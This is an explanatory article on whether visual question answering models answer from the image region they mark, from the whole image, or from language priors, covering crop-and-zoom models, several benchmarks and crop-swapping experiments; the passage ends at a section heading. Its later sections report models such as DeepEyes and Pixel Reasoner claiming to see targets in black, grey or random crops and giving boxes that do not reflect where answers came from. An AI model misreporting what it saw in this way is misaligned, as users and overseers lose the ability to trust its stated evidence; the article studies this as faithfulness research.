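# Does a visual question answering model answer from the region it localises or from its own priors?

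## How a model picks a region and then answers

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about an image. Some questions depend on one small detail, such as the route number on a distant bus. A typical system has a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors, and a language-model decoder, which takes in those vectors with the question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many systems add a localiser, which marks one region of the image, usually with a box, as the evidence for the answer. The localiser can be a separate network, but in most recent systems it is the decoder itself, which writes the box's coordinates as text before the answer.

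Decoders learn regularities from enormous amounts of text, such as that bananas are yellow and stop signs are red. A model's language prior is the answer it would favour from the question's wording alone. A model can therefore mark a sensible-looking box and then give the answer it would have given without the image. The output looks the same as when the decoder takes the answer from the box. Only experiments can show whether the answer depends on the marked region, on patterns learned from text, or on the rest of the image.

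A model usually marks a region so that the encoder can process it at a higher resolution. Wu and Xie (2023), in *V*\*, note that vision encoders often train on images of 224 × 224 or 336 × 336 pixels, and that systems shrink larger images to fit. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 336, a mug 60 pixels across ends up about 5 pixels across. If the system instead cuts out the mug with its surroundings and enlarges this crop, the mug covers more pixels of the encoder's input. Newer encoders accept larger images, but each image still takes up room in the decoder's limited input. Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-o3*, lowered the cap on every image from roughly 12 million pixels to 2 million so that they could fit more crops into each run.

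### Four ways a region can reach the decoder

A system's design limits how much the region it picks can affect its answer. The strictest design gives the decoder only the cropped region and the question, so any visual information it uses must come from that region. This makes region-only pipelines, discussed in a later section, a clean test case. They are also brittle, because the decoder gets no useful visual information when the system picks the wrong region.

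A far more common design gives the model the crop along with the full image. Wu and Xie's SEAL is an early example. Its language model first checks whether the features of the whole image are enough to answer. If they are not, it lists the objects needed, and a search model looks for each one. The decoder then answers from a working memory that holds the question, the whole image, the crops and their coordinates. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) documents a set-up in which the zoom tool of Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, follows the same pattern. The model writes the box's coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the tool converts them to pixels, cuts out the region and returns it as a new image. The original stays available as image 0, and the model can crop it again or crop an earlier crop.

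*VGR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) skips the second pass through the encoder and instead inserts stored feature vectors from the chosen box into the decoder's text.

The remaining design predicts a box alongside the answer and sends nothing from inside the box back to the decoder. Here the box is closer to an annotation, and how much it contributes to the answer depends on details that are easy to misread. LaAP-Net, which Han, Huang and Han (2020), in *Finding the Evidence*, designed for questions about text in images, shows how easy. Its decoder produces a vector y for each word of the answer. A small network computes four box coordinates b from y, and the model then forms a new vector:

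z = y + g ∘ (Wb + c)

W and c are learned weights that map the four coordinates to a vector the length of y, g is a learned gate that scales each entry, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Text-recognition software has already listed the words in the image, and the model adds each word's box to that word's vector in the same way. The model then scores each listed word by how well its vector matches z, uses z to score a fixed list of 5,000 frequent words, and outputs the highest-scoring word from either list.

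The predicted box is used to compute the answer, because every score in the equation depends on z, and z contains the box coordinates b. Han and colleagues nevertheless write that the box is "not explicitly used in generating the answer". This is defensible only in the narrower sense that no rule makes the model copy the word inside the box, and the model never goes back to the image to look there. Because the model computes b from y, the box gives the decoder no new visual information, but it does supply a position to compare with the positions of the listed words.

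Adding the box predictor had a small and uneven effect on accuracy. In the otherwise complete model, it raised validation accuracy on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, from 40.49% to 40.68%, equivalent to about ten more correct answers out of 5,000. An older model, M4C, gained 0.95 points from the predictor when it also had LaAP-Net's richer word features. Without those features, the predictor lowered the accuracy of Han and colleagues' own model from 39.86% to 39.37%.

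*Locate Then Generate* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the predicted box a more definite role in answering the same kind of question. Its localiser predicts a region, and each recognised word gets a visual score equal to the share of its box that lies inside that region. A language network gives each word a second score, and a learned switch mixes the two. The selected words then go to BART, a pretrained text model, with the question and the full list of recognised words but no pixels from the image.

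On ST-VQA, another scene-text benchmark, BART reached 48.02% with only the question and the word list, and 52.21% when it also had the selected words. So the location step helped, but most of the correct answers did not need it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the software recognised "states", "of" and "america" on a coin but missed "united". BART can still write "united states of america" by using its knowledge of English to supply the missing word, so a language prior can sometimes lead to a correct answer.

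### The crop-and-zoom models and their benchmarks

Recent work centres on crop-and-zoom models, vision-language models that request crops while reasoning and receive them as further images. OpenAI's o3 brought the approach to wide attention in 2025 under the phrase "thinking with images". Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a survey, contrast it with the older habit of encoding an image once and doing all further reasoning in text. OpenAI has not disclosed how o3 works inside, and researchers who want to tamper with a crop before the decoder receives it turn to open models. Six of these recur:

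- DeepEyes writes box coordinates, and the resulting crops join the running context. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with a bonus for runs that include a crop and end in a correct answer.
- Pixel Reasoner can zoom into images and pick out frames of a video. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, first trained it on worked examples and then rewarded it for trying visual operations on questions where it seldom did so.
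- CodeV makes its crops by writing Python code. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, reward crops that show an object relevant to the question, on top of the reward for a correct answer.
- Mini-o3, from Lai and colleagues, can go on cropping for tens of turns, although its training runs stopped at six.
- Thyme, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, also writes code, which can rotate an image or raise its contrast as well as crop it; a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, runs the code and returns the result.
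- Qwen3-VL, which Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, document, is a general-purpose family rather than a specialist. Researchers on this question mostly test its 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions.

DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, CodeV and Mini-o3 all start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent results would be.

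Two benchmarks, V\*Bench and HR-Bench, appear in almost all of this work. V\*Bench (or V\*) is Wu and Xie's collection of high-resolution images with questions about small details, either an attribute of one object or the spatial relation between two. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (2024) introduced HR-Bench, which contains 200 questions on 8K images and also has a 4K version. Its makers drew boxes around objects by hand, had GPT-4o write questions and answers from the cropped objects, and asked human experts to remove wrong or ambiguous ones. This procedure favours questions for which the right crop is sufficient, meaning that it alone contains enough to answer. It doesn't guarantee that the crop is necessary, because a model that resolves the object in the full image can answer without zooming in.

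### Three routes from image to answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, set the situation out as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Write I for the image, Q for the question, T for the model's request to crop a certain region, O for the crop that comes back and Y for the answer. Three routes lead to Y:

- the region route, I and Q → T → O → Y
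- the direct route, I and Q → Y
- the shortcut, T → Y

In the region route, the model uses the image and question to choose a region, the tool crops it, and the content of the crop shapes the answer. A box displayed on a screen suggests that the model took this route. The direct route needs no crop because the decoder already has the question and the full image. In the shortcut, requesting a crop can shift the answer whatever the crop contains, for instance by raising the model's confidence in a guess it had already formed. When a model crops several times, the same graph repeats, and each request can depend on every earlier crop.

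The region route supplies a crop of the original photograph, which may contain detail missing from the encoder's shrunken version. Where the encoder has already captured that detail, the crop is redundant, and the model can answer using the direct route alone.

How often that happens varies a good deal by model. Wang and colleagues tested the same models with the crop tool and with a prompt that omitted it. DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V\* both ways. Mini-o3 scored 55.0% with crops and 33.7% without them on VisualProbe, a harder benchmark that Lai and colleagues built around tiny targets and many distractors. DeepEyes's equal scores show that the full image is enough for a large share of V\* questions, but they don't prove that the model ignores its crops, since crops may improve some answers and worsen others.

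An answer that bypasses the crop can still rest on visual evidence, because the direct route starts from both the question and the full image. If an experimenter spoils the crop and the answer stays the same, the model did not need the crop for that answer. But this result does not show whether the decoder used the object in the full image or relied on the language prior, guessing from the question's wording. That difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the system.

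### Faithful, plausible and accurate

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on explaining language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge who sees a convincing rationale for a prediction about reoffending will assume it is the model's actual reasoning.

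A marked region serves as a small explanation of the model's answer, namely that the answer depends on what is inside the box. The region is faithful if the answer does depend on that content, and plausible if the region or the answer looks reasonable to a person. Accuracy is separate from both and refers to whether the answer is correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement nor human labels, a point much VQA research has ignored. People cannot see how the model reached its output, and a label records where the model should have looked. Comparing a model's box with a hand-drawn one therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area they cover together, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Han and colleagues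 took high IoU as a sign that LaAP-Net had used the image rather than the statistics of the dataset. High IoU suggests that the model found the word, but it does not show whether the answer would have changed if the box had been elsewhere.

Researchers working on crop-and-zoom models also use "faithful" in different senses. Hou and colleagues call a run faithful if at least one crop shows an object the question is about. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a model's behavior faithful if its reasoning and output match the content of the crop, even if the model zoomed into the wrong place. This second sense is much closer to dependence but not identical to it, because a model can describe a crop correctly and then take its answer from somewhere else.

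To state the differences exactly, let P(Y | …) be the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers under certain inputs. The language prior is P(Y | Q). The change from P(Y | Q) to P(Y | I, Q) is the effect of whole-image evidence, meaning whatever the decoder can see in the full image regardless of the marked region. A region is sufficient if P(Y | Q, O) already favours the right answer. To test faithfulness, an experimenter compares P(Y | I, Q, T, O) with P(Y | I, Q, T, O′), where O′ is a different crop and everything else stays fixed. Deliberately changing a single input in this way is called an intervention. The gap between the two sets of probabilities can be large, small or zero, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's further argument that faithfulness comes in degrees and that strict, all-or-nothing faithfulness will probably never be found.

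### A mug on the far desk

In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows an office with a blue mug on the far desk, a red mug on a desk nearer the camera, and no white mug. Someone asks, "What colour is the mug on the far desk?" The model puts its box around the red mug, so the crop shows the red mug. Without an image, the model's most likely answer to a question about a mug's colour is "white".

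| The model answers | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| "Red" | The region: the crop shows a red mug |
| "White" | The language prior: nothing in the photograph supports it |
| "Blue" | The whole image: the far mug is visible there and not in the crop |
| "Wooden" | Unclear: perhaps the desk in the crop, perhaps a breakdown |
| "The far desk is not in this crop" | The region, checked against the question |

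The answer "red" is wrong but faithful, since it follows from the box on the red mug. A user who saw that box next to the correct answer, "blue", would have good reason to be puzzled, because the answer doesn't depend on the box. When the model says the target is missing, its response does depend on the region, because it would have no grounds for saying so if the crop had shown the far desk. This is arguably the best of the five responses, at least if the model then crops again.

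The case is informative only because the box is in the wrong place. If it had landed on the blue mug, the region and the whole image would both predict "blue", and a correct answer would not show which one the model had used. The colours matter too, because if the model's most likely guess for mugs were blue, the language prior would also predict "blue".

Even with a misplaced box, one answer is weak evidence. The firmer test is to swap the crop, which a later section covers. The experimenter puts a green mug in the crop and leaves the photograph, the question and the model's request unchanged. If the answer changes from "red" to "green", it follows the region. If it stays "red", it comes from something other than the crop's content, perhaps the text of the model's own request, which had already described the mug as red. If the answer was "blue" and stays "blue", the crop is not the source,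 but the swap cannot show whether the model used the photograph or made a lucky guess. To find out, the experimenter has to repaint the far mug or remove the photograph.

An answer can also depend on more than one source. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 90% before it crops the image and 60% after it receives the crop of the red mug, while the probability of "red" rises from 2% to 35%. The model prints "blue" both times, so an experiment that records only printed answers will score the crop as having had no effect, even though it changed the probabilities substantially.

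## Scoring the answer and the region together

The simplest experiments score the model's output without altering the model. The experimenter marks each answer right or wrong, checks whether the region matches one that people drew, and counts how often each of the four combinations occurs. In the office photograph, "blue" with a box on the far mug is a right answer with a good region. "Blue" with a box on the red mug is a right answer with a poor region, which raises the suspicion that the model never used its region. "White" with a box on the far mug is a wrong answer with a good region.

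Each question needs a score for both the answer and the region, because separate averages don't show how often both are right. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and finds a good region on 60% might do both on anywhere from 20% to 60% of questions.

### VistaQA and its GROVE score

*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,157 questions for scoring the answer and the region together. A model has to answer in its own words and mark its evidence with masks, which trace an object's outline instead of boxing it. The image contains the evidence for 843 of the questions. For the other 314, the object is missing from the image, and the correct response is to say so and mark nothing.

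A language model compares each answer with a reference answer and gives a score S_a of 1 or 0. For the masks, a program pairs the model's masks with the reference masks, adds up the IoU of the pairs, and divides by the number of masks in whichever set is larger. The result, S_m, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses an object or marks one too many. The GROVE score for a question combines the two:

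GROVE = 100 × √( max(S_a, 0.1) × max(S_m, 0.1) )

The floor of 0.1 prevents a failure on either the answer or the mask from cancelling all credit for the other. Scores range from 10, for a wrong answer with a useless mask, to 100, for a right answer with a perfect mask.

In two of the benchmark's examples, models got only the answer or only the region right. Four models correctly described some stained-glass windows as circular but masked irrelevant parts of the picture, and scored between 34 and 43. On another question, several models masked a blue vehicle well, with S_m above 0.7, but said it was to the right of a truck when it was ahead, and scored between 27 and 31. Scoring only the answers or only the masks would have missed one of these errors. It isn't clear from either example where the answer came from. The models had the whole picture of the windows, so they may have used the right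 region despite masking the wrong one, but round stained-glass windows are common enough that a guess might also have worked.

The best system that Nasr Azadani and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-Thinking paired with the segmentation model SAM3, averaged 45.5. On the 843 questions with evidence, Gemini 3 paired with SAM3 answered about as well (70.3% correct, against 69.2% for the GPT-5.4-Thinking pairing), but its average mask score was much lower (13.8% against 32.6%). In these pairings the answering model writes a phrase and SAM3 turns it into masks, so a bad mask can come from the phrase or from SAM3, and the lower score doesn't establish that Gemini 3 looked in worse places. While building the benchmark, the team found that SAM3 often failed to pick out the right object from a text prompt.

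GROVE also gives the same score, 32, to a right answer with a useless mask and to a wrong answer with a perfect mask. Distinguishing the two cases requires the four separate counts.

### 843 questions sorted four ways

A November 2026 entry to the benchmark supplies those counts. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Ungroundable*, chained several open models together without further training. Qwen3.6-27B answers the question and boxes its evidence, and SAM3 turns the boxes into masks. The chain scored 54.7, nine points above the previous best. Ishraq and colleagues call evidence good when S_m is at least 0.5, and their percentages and totals give these counts for the 843 questions with evidence:

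| | Good evidence | Weak evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 222 (26.3%) | 255 (30.2%) | 477 |
| Wrong answer | 74 (8.8%) | 292 (34.6%) | 366 |
| Total | 296 | 547 | 843 |

In the top row, 222 of the 477 right answers (47%) had good evidence, and the other 255 came with a region that failed the test. The columns show that the system was right on 75% of questions where its evidence was good (222 of 296) and on 47% where it was weak (255 of 547). If getting the answer right and having good evidence were unrelated, about 167 questions would be in the top left cell instead of 222.

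The boxes cannot have caused the 28-point gap by helping the model answer, because the model wrote its answer before the boxes, as the prompt specified. (A later step raised 23 counting answers to match other models' counts, too few to matter here.) The gap may arise because a model that sees an object clearly can both describe it and box it, or because the model settles on an answer and then boxes something that fits.

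Some of the gap comes from the pipeline. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks whether the image contains what the question assumes. If the check fails, the pipeline replaces the answer with a denial and deletes the masks. This happened by mistake on 110 of the 843 questions, 63 of which had been answered correctly. Each mistake puts a question in the bottom right cell, regardless of what the answering model saw. Without those 110 questions, accuracy with weak evidence is 255 of 437, or 58%, and the gap shrinks to 17 points, assuming that the judge marked all the denials wrong.

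The top right cell, right answers with weak evidence, is also less alarming than it looks. If a question has one reference mask and the model gives two, S_m cannot exceed 0.5, however well one of them fits. Extra masks accompanied 161 right answers, equivalent to 63% of that cell. Ishraq and colleagues checked the masks that matched an object and found them as accurate as those in answers without extra masks. The prompt asked for every object the answer relied on, so a model that marked both the mug and the desk would have been following instructions.

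### Boxes that contradict the answer

Overlap is a poor test for questions about several objects. If a satellite image shows ten storage tanks and a model answers "ten" but boxes only nine, its boxes would score well for overlap but contradict its answer. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* to argue for testing whether the boxes support the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

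Their program treats an object as covered if the centre of its reference box lies inside any box the model drew. It then applies a rule for each type of question:

- For "Are there any ships?", a "yes" needs at least one covered ship and a "no" needs none.
- For a counting question, the number of covered objects must equal the number in the answer.
- For "Are there more tennis courts than basketball courts?", a "yes" needs more covered tennis courts than basketball courts, and a "no" needs the opposite or a tie.

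Evidence support is the share of questions on which the boxes pass. Joint success is the share on which the boxes pass and the answer is correct. Guo and colleagues calculated both measures on 9,699 of the benchmark's 15,027 questions, excluding those that ask whether an absent object is present.

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, another general-purpose model, answered almost equally well on the full benchmark, at 77.5% and 76.9%. But Qwen3-VL-8B had evidence support of 80.1% and joint success of 63.8%, compared with 50.8% and 40.8% for InternVL3-8B. GeoChat, a model for aerial and satellite images, had the largest share of right answers without support, at 50.8%. Counting caused the most trouble. On more than a fifth of the counting questions, Qwen3-VL-8B gave a wrong answer and drew boxes that agreed with it. A model would do this whether it counted its own boxes or picked a number first and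 then drew that many.

The test does not require precise boxes. One box around the entire image would cover every object and so support every correct count. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 80% support although only 10% of the objects had a box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

GeoChat is a useful case for the causal question because the researchers asked for its answers and boxes in separate requests and left the answer out of the request for boxes, so neither output could influence the other. Even so, the published percentages imply that GeoChat was right on 82% of questions when its boxes supported its answer and on 47% when they did not.

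### One object among dozens

In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) wrote questions whose main difficulty is finding the right object. Each target shares its image with an average of 48 other objects of the same category. A typical question is about the bottle with a blue handle on the top shelf of the rightmost steel rack. Six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about an object's attributes and also had to identify the object, either by picking it from four boxes drawn on the image or by writing its coordinates with the image unmarked.

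When models picked the right box, they answered 35% to 53% of the questions correctly, only 2 to 17 points more than when they picked a wrong box. A model can find the right bottle and still misread it, so identifying the object was often not enough to answer correctly.

The results depended heavily on how the model had to report its region. On the same questions, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the right object 68% of the time when it picked from four boxes and 24% of the time when it wrote coordinates. The share of questions with a right answer but a wrong region rose from 13% to 33%, so an auditor who used coordinates would find more than twice as many suspect answers. Much of the change comes from the number of alternatives, since the model picked from only four boxes but the median image has about 14 annotated objects.

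### Why good regions accompany right answers

A smaller study of driving scenes shows the same pattern with camera views instead of boxes. In *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 six camera views with each multiple-choice question and asked for the answer and the view that supported it. On 59 test questions, the model got the answer right 54 times, the view right 44 times and both right 42 times. The table compares this result with the earlier ones. Most of its figures come from dividing the published percentages.

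| Study | System | Test for the region | Right answers when it passed | Right answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishraq and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B chain | Mask score of 0.5 or more | 75% | 47% |
| Guo and colleagues | GeoChat | Boxes support the answer | 82% | 47% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Boxes support the answer | 80% | 19% |
| Mundra and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Right choice of four boxes | 48% | 41% |
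| Mundra and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Right coordinates | 59% | 44% |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Right camera view | 95% | 80% |

The gap is in the same direction in every row, even for the Qwen3.6-27B chain and GeoChat, whose boxes could not have influenced their answers. Such a gap is therefore not evidence that the answer depends on the region.

Easy questions are the most likely explanation. A large, well-lit object is easy to describe and easy to box, while a tiny or half-hidden one is hard to do either with, so good regions and right answers will tend to occur together even in a model whose answers don't depend on its boxes. The type of question can have the same effect. GeoChat's boxes supported its answer on 63% of the questions about whether something was present, where a box around one ship is enough, and on 9% of the counting questions, where missing one object means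 failure. Pooling the two types produces a correlation between support and accuracy even if none exists within either type. Mundra and colleagues do not interpret their own gaps as causal for this reason, and because each way of reporting a region adds its own demands.

A model can also score well on the region by guessing. In the driving task, the organisers' baseline named the right camera view 78% of the time, more often than GPT-5.6 did. But when each of the six views was weighted equally, the baseline averaged 16.67%, or one in six, which is what a program scores by naming the same camera every time.

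### What a right answer with a poor region can mean

A model may answer from parts of the image outside the region it localises. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) tested models on V\* and counted an answer's crops as good if they covered, on average, at least 75% of each reference box. The crops were good for 85% of answers from OpenAI's o3 and 37% of those from Pixel Reasoner. Yet Pixel Reasoner got 80.5% of its answers right, so at least 43% of its answers were right despite a poor crop. Evidence from the whole image is the obvious explanation, since the full photograph is enough for many V\* questions. The measure somewhat favours o3, because it scores each reference box by the crop that covers it best, and o3 made three crops per answer on average, compared with Pixel Reasoner's 1.1.

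The answer may also be a guess. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the wrong coordinates on the crowded images, it answered 37% of questions correctly. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of attribute would score 34% on the whole benchmark. A model could therefore get nearly all of those right answers without using the image, although a similar score doesn't prove that it guessed.

Another possibility is that the box doesn't show which part of the image the model used. A model can use the right part and still write the wrong coordinates, because writing coordinates is a separate skill. Written boxes can also differ from the model's internal attention, as a later section explains. Changing how Qwen3-VL-8B reported its region raised its share of suspect answers from 13% to 33%, so at least some of those answers probably reflect trouble with coordinates.

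Finally, a good region may score poorly because the reference is too strict. Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026), in *ViDoRe V3*, had experts box the evidence for questions about document pages, and the boxes of different experts overlapped with an average IoU of only 0.50. The experts usually agreed on the relevant content but differed in how much of its surroundings to include. A model that copied one expert's boxes exactly would, on average, score only 0.50 against another's, which is no higher than a pass threshold of 0.5.

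Loose crops get even lower IoU scores. In another test by Mundra and colleagues, models chose a crop and then answered from it, and the average crop was 459 by 479 pixels. An object 150 pixels square entirely inside such a crop would have an IoU of about 0.10. Accuracy was 39% for crops with an IoU below 0.25 and 49% for those above 0.75, but it did not rise steadily in between. A description such as "the plant next to the blue kettle" can also require a crop that extends well beyond the reference box, and *LOCI* (2026) documents crops that fail an IoU threshold of 5% but contain everything the question needs. Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured how much of the reference box lies inside the crop because that measure does not penalise loose crops. However, it gives a perfect score to a crop of the whole image.

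Scoring the answer and the region together is still a good way to find answers worth checking. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained a small model to judge whether an answer was right, whether the crops showed the relevant objects, and whether the answer fitted the crops, and used its scores to decide which answers to withhold. On V\*, this filter let o3 answer 23% of the questions while keeping errors to 5%. A filter of the same size trained only on whether answers were right let through almost none at that error rate. A poor region is therefore a useful warning even when the cause of the answer is unknown. Identifying the cause requires intervening on the region or on what the model can see.

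## What models say after looking at the wrong region

When a model marks the wrong region, its answer can suggest where the answer came from, as in the hypothetical office photograph. Researchers have published real examples of most of the answers in that case, and one team has measured how often models detect that a crop doesn't show the target.

### Answers that are true of the wrong region

Some of the clearest examples come from a model that estimates a viewpoint instead of drawing a box. *Loc3R-VLM* (Qu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives its model 32 frames from a video of a room, a description of where someone is standing, and a question to answer from that position. Two extra tokens between the description and the question carry the model's estimates of the person's position and direction, which the decoder can use when it writes the answer. These estimates are often wrong. On SQA3D,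 a benchmark with 719 such descriptions in its test set, the estimated position was within a metre of the true one 75.9% of the time, and the direction was within 30 degrees 63.0% of the time.

Qu and colleagues show examples in which the model inferred the wrong viewpoint and gave a wrong answer that fitted it. Suppose the door is to the left of someone facing the window. If the model infers that the person is facing the opposite way, the answer that fits is that the door is on the right. This is the same kind of mistake as answering "red" when the box is on the red mug.

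The examples suggest that the model answers from its estimated viewpoint, but they are only a selection. Left-or-right questions also have only one wrong answer, so a wrong guess looks the same as an answer from a reversed viewpoint. Qu and colleagues found that answers were much more accurate when the estimated position was within a metre of the true one and the direction within 45 degrees. They take this as a sign that the model uses its estimate. As with boxes, the gap could also arise because some questions are easier both to localise and to answer.

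*LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, because it records a model's answers before and after a crop was added. The model was asked what is prohibited when driving on the street in a photograph. From the full photograph, it correctly answered "speeding". With an added crop in which the words "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!" on a road sign stood out, it answered "slow down". The photograph and the question stayed the same, so the crop must have changed the answer.

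"Slow down" is an accurate reading of the sign but the wrong answer, because the question asks what drivers must not do. The crop was in a sensible place, since 20 zones are meant to prevent speeding, but its most prominent words were about what drivers should do. The first answer, "speeding", may not have depended much on the photograph, because many people would guess it from the question alone. If so, the model went from a lucky guess to a mistake based on evidence after the crop, and an accuracy score would show only that it got worse.

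An answer can also be reasonable and true of the model's region even when that region fails the overlap test. In *Weakly Supervised Grounding for VQA in Vision-Language Transformers*, Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) worked with an earlier kind of model that does not output a box, so they took its region from its attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the image. Asked "where is the giraffe?", the model gave most weight to the giraffe's surroundings and answered "zoo".

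Khan and colleagues list this as a grounding failure because the region overlapped too little with the reference box, but they consider the model's choice of region sensible. The surroundings distinguish a zoo from a savannah, so they may be better evidence for this question than the giraffe. But the example doesn't show where the answer came from, because zoos are a common place to photograph giraffes and a model could answer "zoo" without using the fence or the trees.

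### Right answers despite the region

Loc3R-VLM sometimes answered correctly after inferring the wrong viewpoint. Qu and colleagues found that this often happened when the viewpoint was hard to infer but the question was easy, either because common knowledge was enough to answer it or because the object it asked about appeared only once in the room. The model can answer common-knowledge questions from its language prior. It can answer questions about a unique object from the video as a whole, since the colour of a room's only sofa, for example, is the same from every position.

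Replacing the crop helps narrow down the source of a right answer. In one example, where the correct answer was Mickey Mouse, Zhao and colleagues intercepted the crops that Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes had requested and returned a random crop or a black image instead. Both models claimed to see the target in what they received, and both answered correctly. A black image contains nothing to identify Mickey Mouse, so the answer must have come from somewhere else, most likely the full photograph, though the models could also have guessed.

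A user who saw only the box and the answer would have no reason to doubt either model. The box may even have been in the right place, because the researchers changed the returned crop and not the coordinates the model wrote.

### Typical answers that are wrong for this image

A model can also give an answer that suits most images of the same kind but not the one it is shown. *SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) has an example from a model trained to answer questions about short clips of surgery, although the model marks no region for these questions. One question concerned a suction irrigator, which surgeons normally use to rinse an area and clear away blood. In this clip, the surgeon was using it for blunt dissection, which means separating tissue without cutting. The model answered that the tool was clearing blood.

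Perez and colleagues attribute the error to a language prior, and their other results make this believable. The model answered 48.2% of the benchmark's scored questions correctly with the video and 19.1% without it, a gain of 29.1 percentage points. On questions about what an instrument was doing, like this one, the gain was only 12.9 points. Still, the model may have used the frames but misinterpreted them. A stronger check would be to ask about the irrigator without the video and see whether the answer stayed the same.

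The same problem arises for models that do mark a region. A model that calls a blue mug "white" may be guessing, or the mug may look white in bad light. Khan and colleagues measured how often three models' answers were plausible in the real world, a test that calling an apple blue would fail. On GQA, a large benchmark of questions about photographs, between 85% and 87% of the wrong answers passed. The count was not limited to answers that followed a wrong region, so it doesn't measure the effect of looking in the wrong place.

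Some of those answers were wrong only in their wording. In one example, the model looked at the right part of the picture and answered "herd", but the reference answer was "cow". "Herd" is plausible because the model recognised the animals, not because it relied on a prior.

### Irrelevant answers

Irrelevant answers, as "wooden" would be for the office photograph, are much harder to find. Qu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both describe what models say after looking at the wrong region, but neither group reports a clear case of an irrelevant answer.

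The closest examples again come from surgery and involve no marked region. When asked about a safety practice, the model described a dissection step that was taking place, but the question was about an action to control bleeding. When asked why the surgeon did something, it answered "maintain orientation within the surgical field", which Perez and colleagues point out could apply to nearly any dissection. The first answer is true of something else in the scene and the second is generic, so neither is irrelevant in the way that "wooden" is.

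The format of these tests may explain part of the shortage. Most questions in *SUREON*, including both of these, are multiple choice. The model picked the phrase about orientation from a list in which the researchers had designed the wrong options to sound plausible. V\* also uses lists of answers. A model that is no longer responding to the question still has to choose a listed answer, so its choice will look like an ordinary mistake.

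### Claims to see what is not there

The remaining possibility is that the model notices the miss and reports it. To find out how often this happens, Zhao and colleagues ran DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV on V\*, along with FaithTwI, a model they had trained to use its crops more faithfully. They let each run continue until the model first requested a crop, and then replaced the image that the tool returned. The replacement was one of four images:

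- a crop centred on the target
- a random crop from which the target was absent
- a plain grey image
- a plain black image

A separate language model judged whether the next response described the target as visible. The researchers had chosen the images, so they already knew whether the target was there.

The false negative rate is the share of target crops for which the model answers that the target is not visible. The false positive rate is the share of crops without the target for which the model answers that the target is visible. The last column gives accuracy over the target crops and random crops combined.

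| Model | False negatives, target crop | False positives, random crop | False positives, grey | False positives, black | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The false-negative rate and the false-positive rate are each misleading alone. DeepEyes almost never misses a visible target, but a program that always answered "visible" would do even better, with no false negatives. CodeV almost never reports an absent target as visible, but a program that always answered "not visible" would match it. Both programs would have an accuracy of 50%, close to what DeepEyes and CodeV achieved.

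A better measure is how much more often a model reports the target in target crops than in random ones. DeepEyes reported it in about 98% of target crops and 99% of random ones, so the content of the crop made essentially no difference. For CodeV the shares were about 12% and 1%, a gap of 11 percentage points. The gap was 41 points for Pixel Reasoner and 89 for FaithTwI.

CodeV's result is surprising because its training rewarded crops that show the relevant object. In the Mickey Mouse example, it cropped the correct area, responded that the target was absent, cropped again and then answered correctly. A model can evidently learn where to crop without learning to report what the crop shows.

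Pixel Reasoner made far more false claims about blank images than about random crops, although a blank image should be the easiest to reject. This may be because a random crop can contradict the model's priors, for example by showing a patch of road where a sign should be, while a blank image shows nothing that contradicts them. An experimenter who used only blank images would conclude that Pixel Reasoner makes almost no use of its crops, but with only random crops it would seem to use them more.

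FaithTwI scored high in the audit on a behaviour that its developers had trained directly. Its training included worked examples in which the first crop misses the target and the output states this before the next attempt. FaithTwI's developers did not train the other models on such examples.

### The models' own crops

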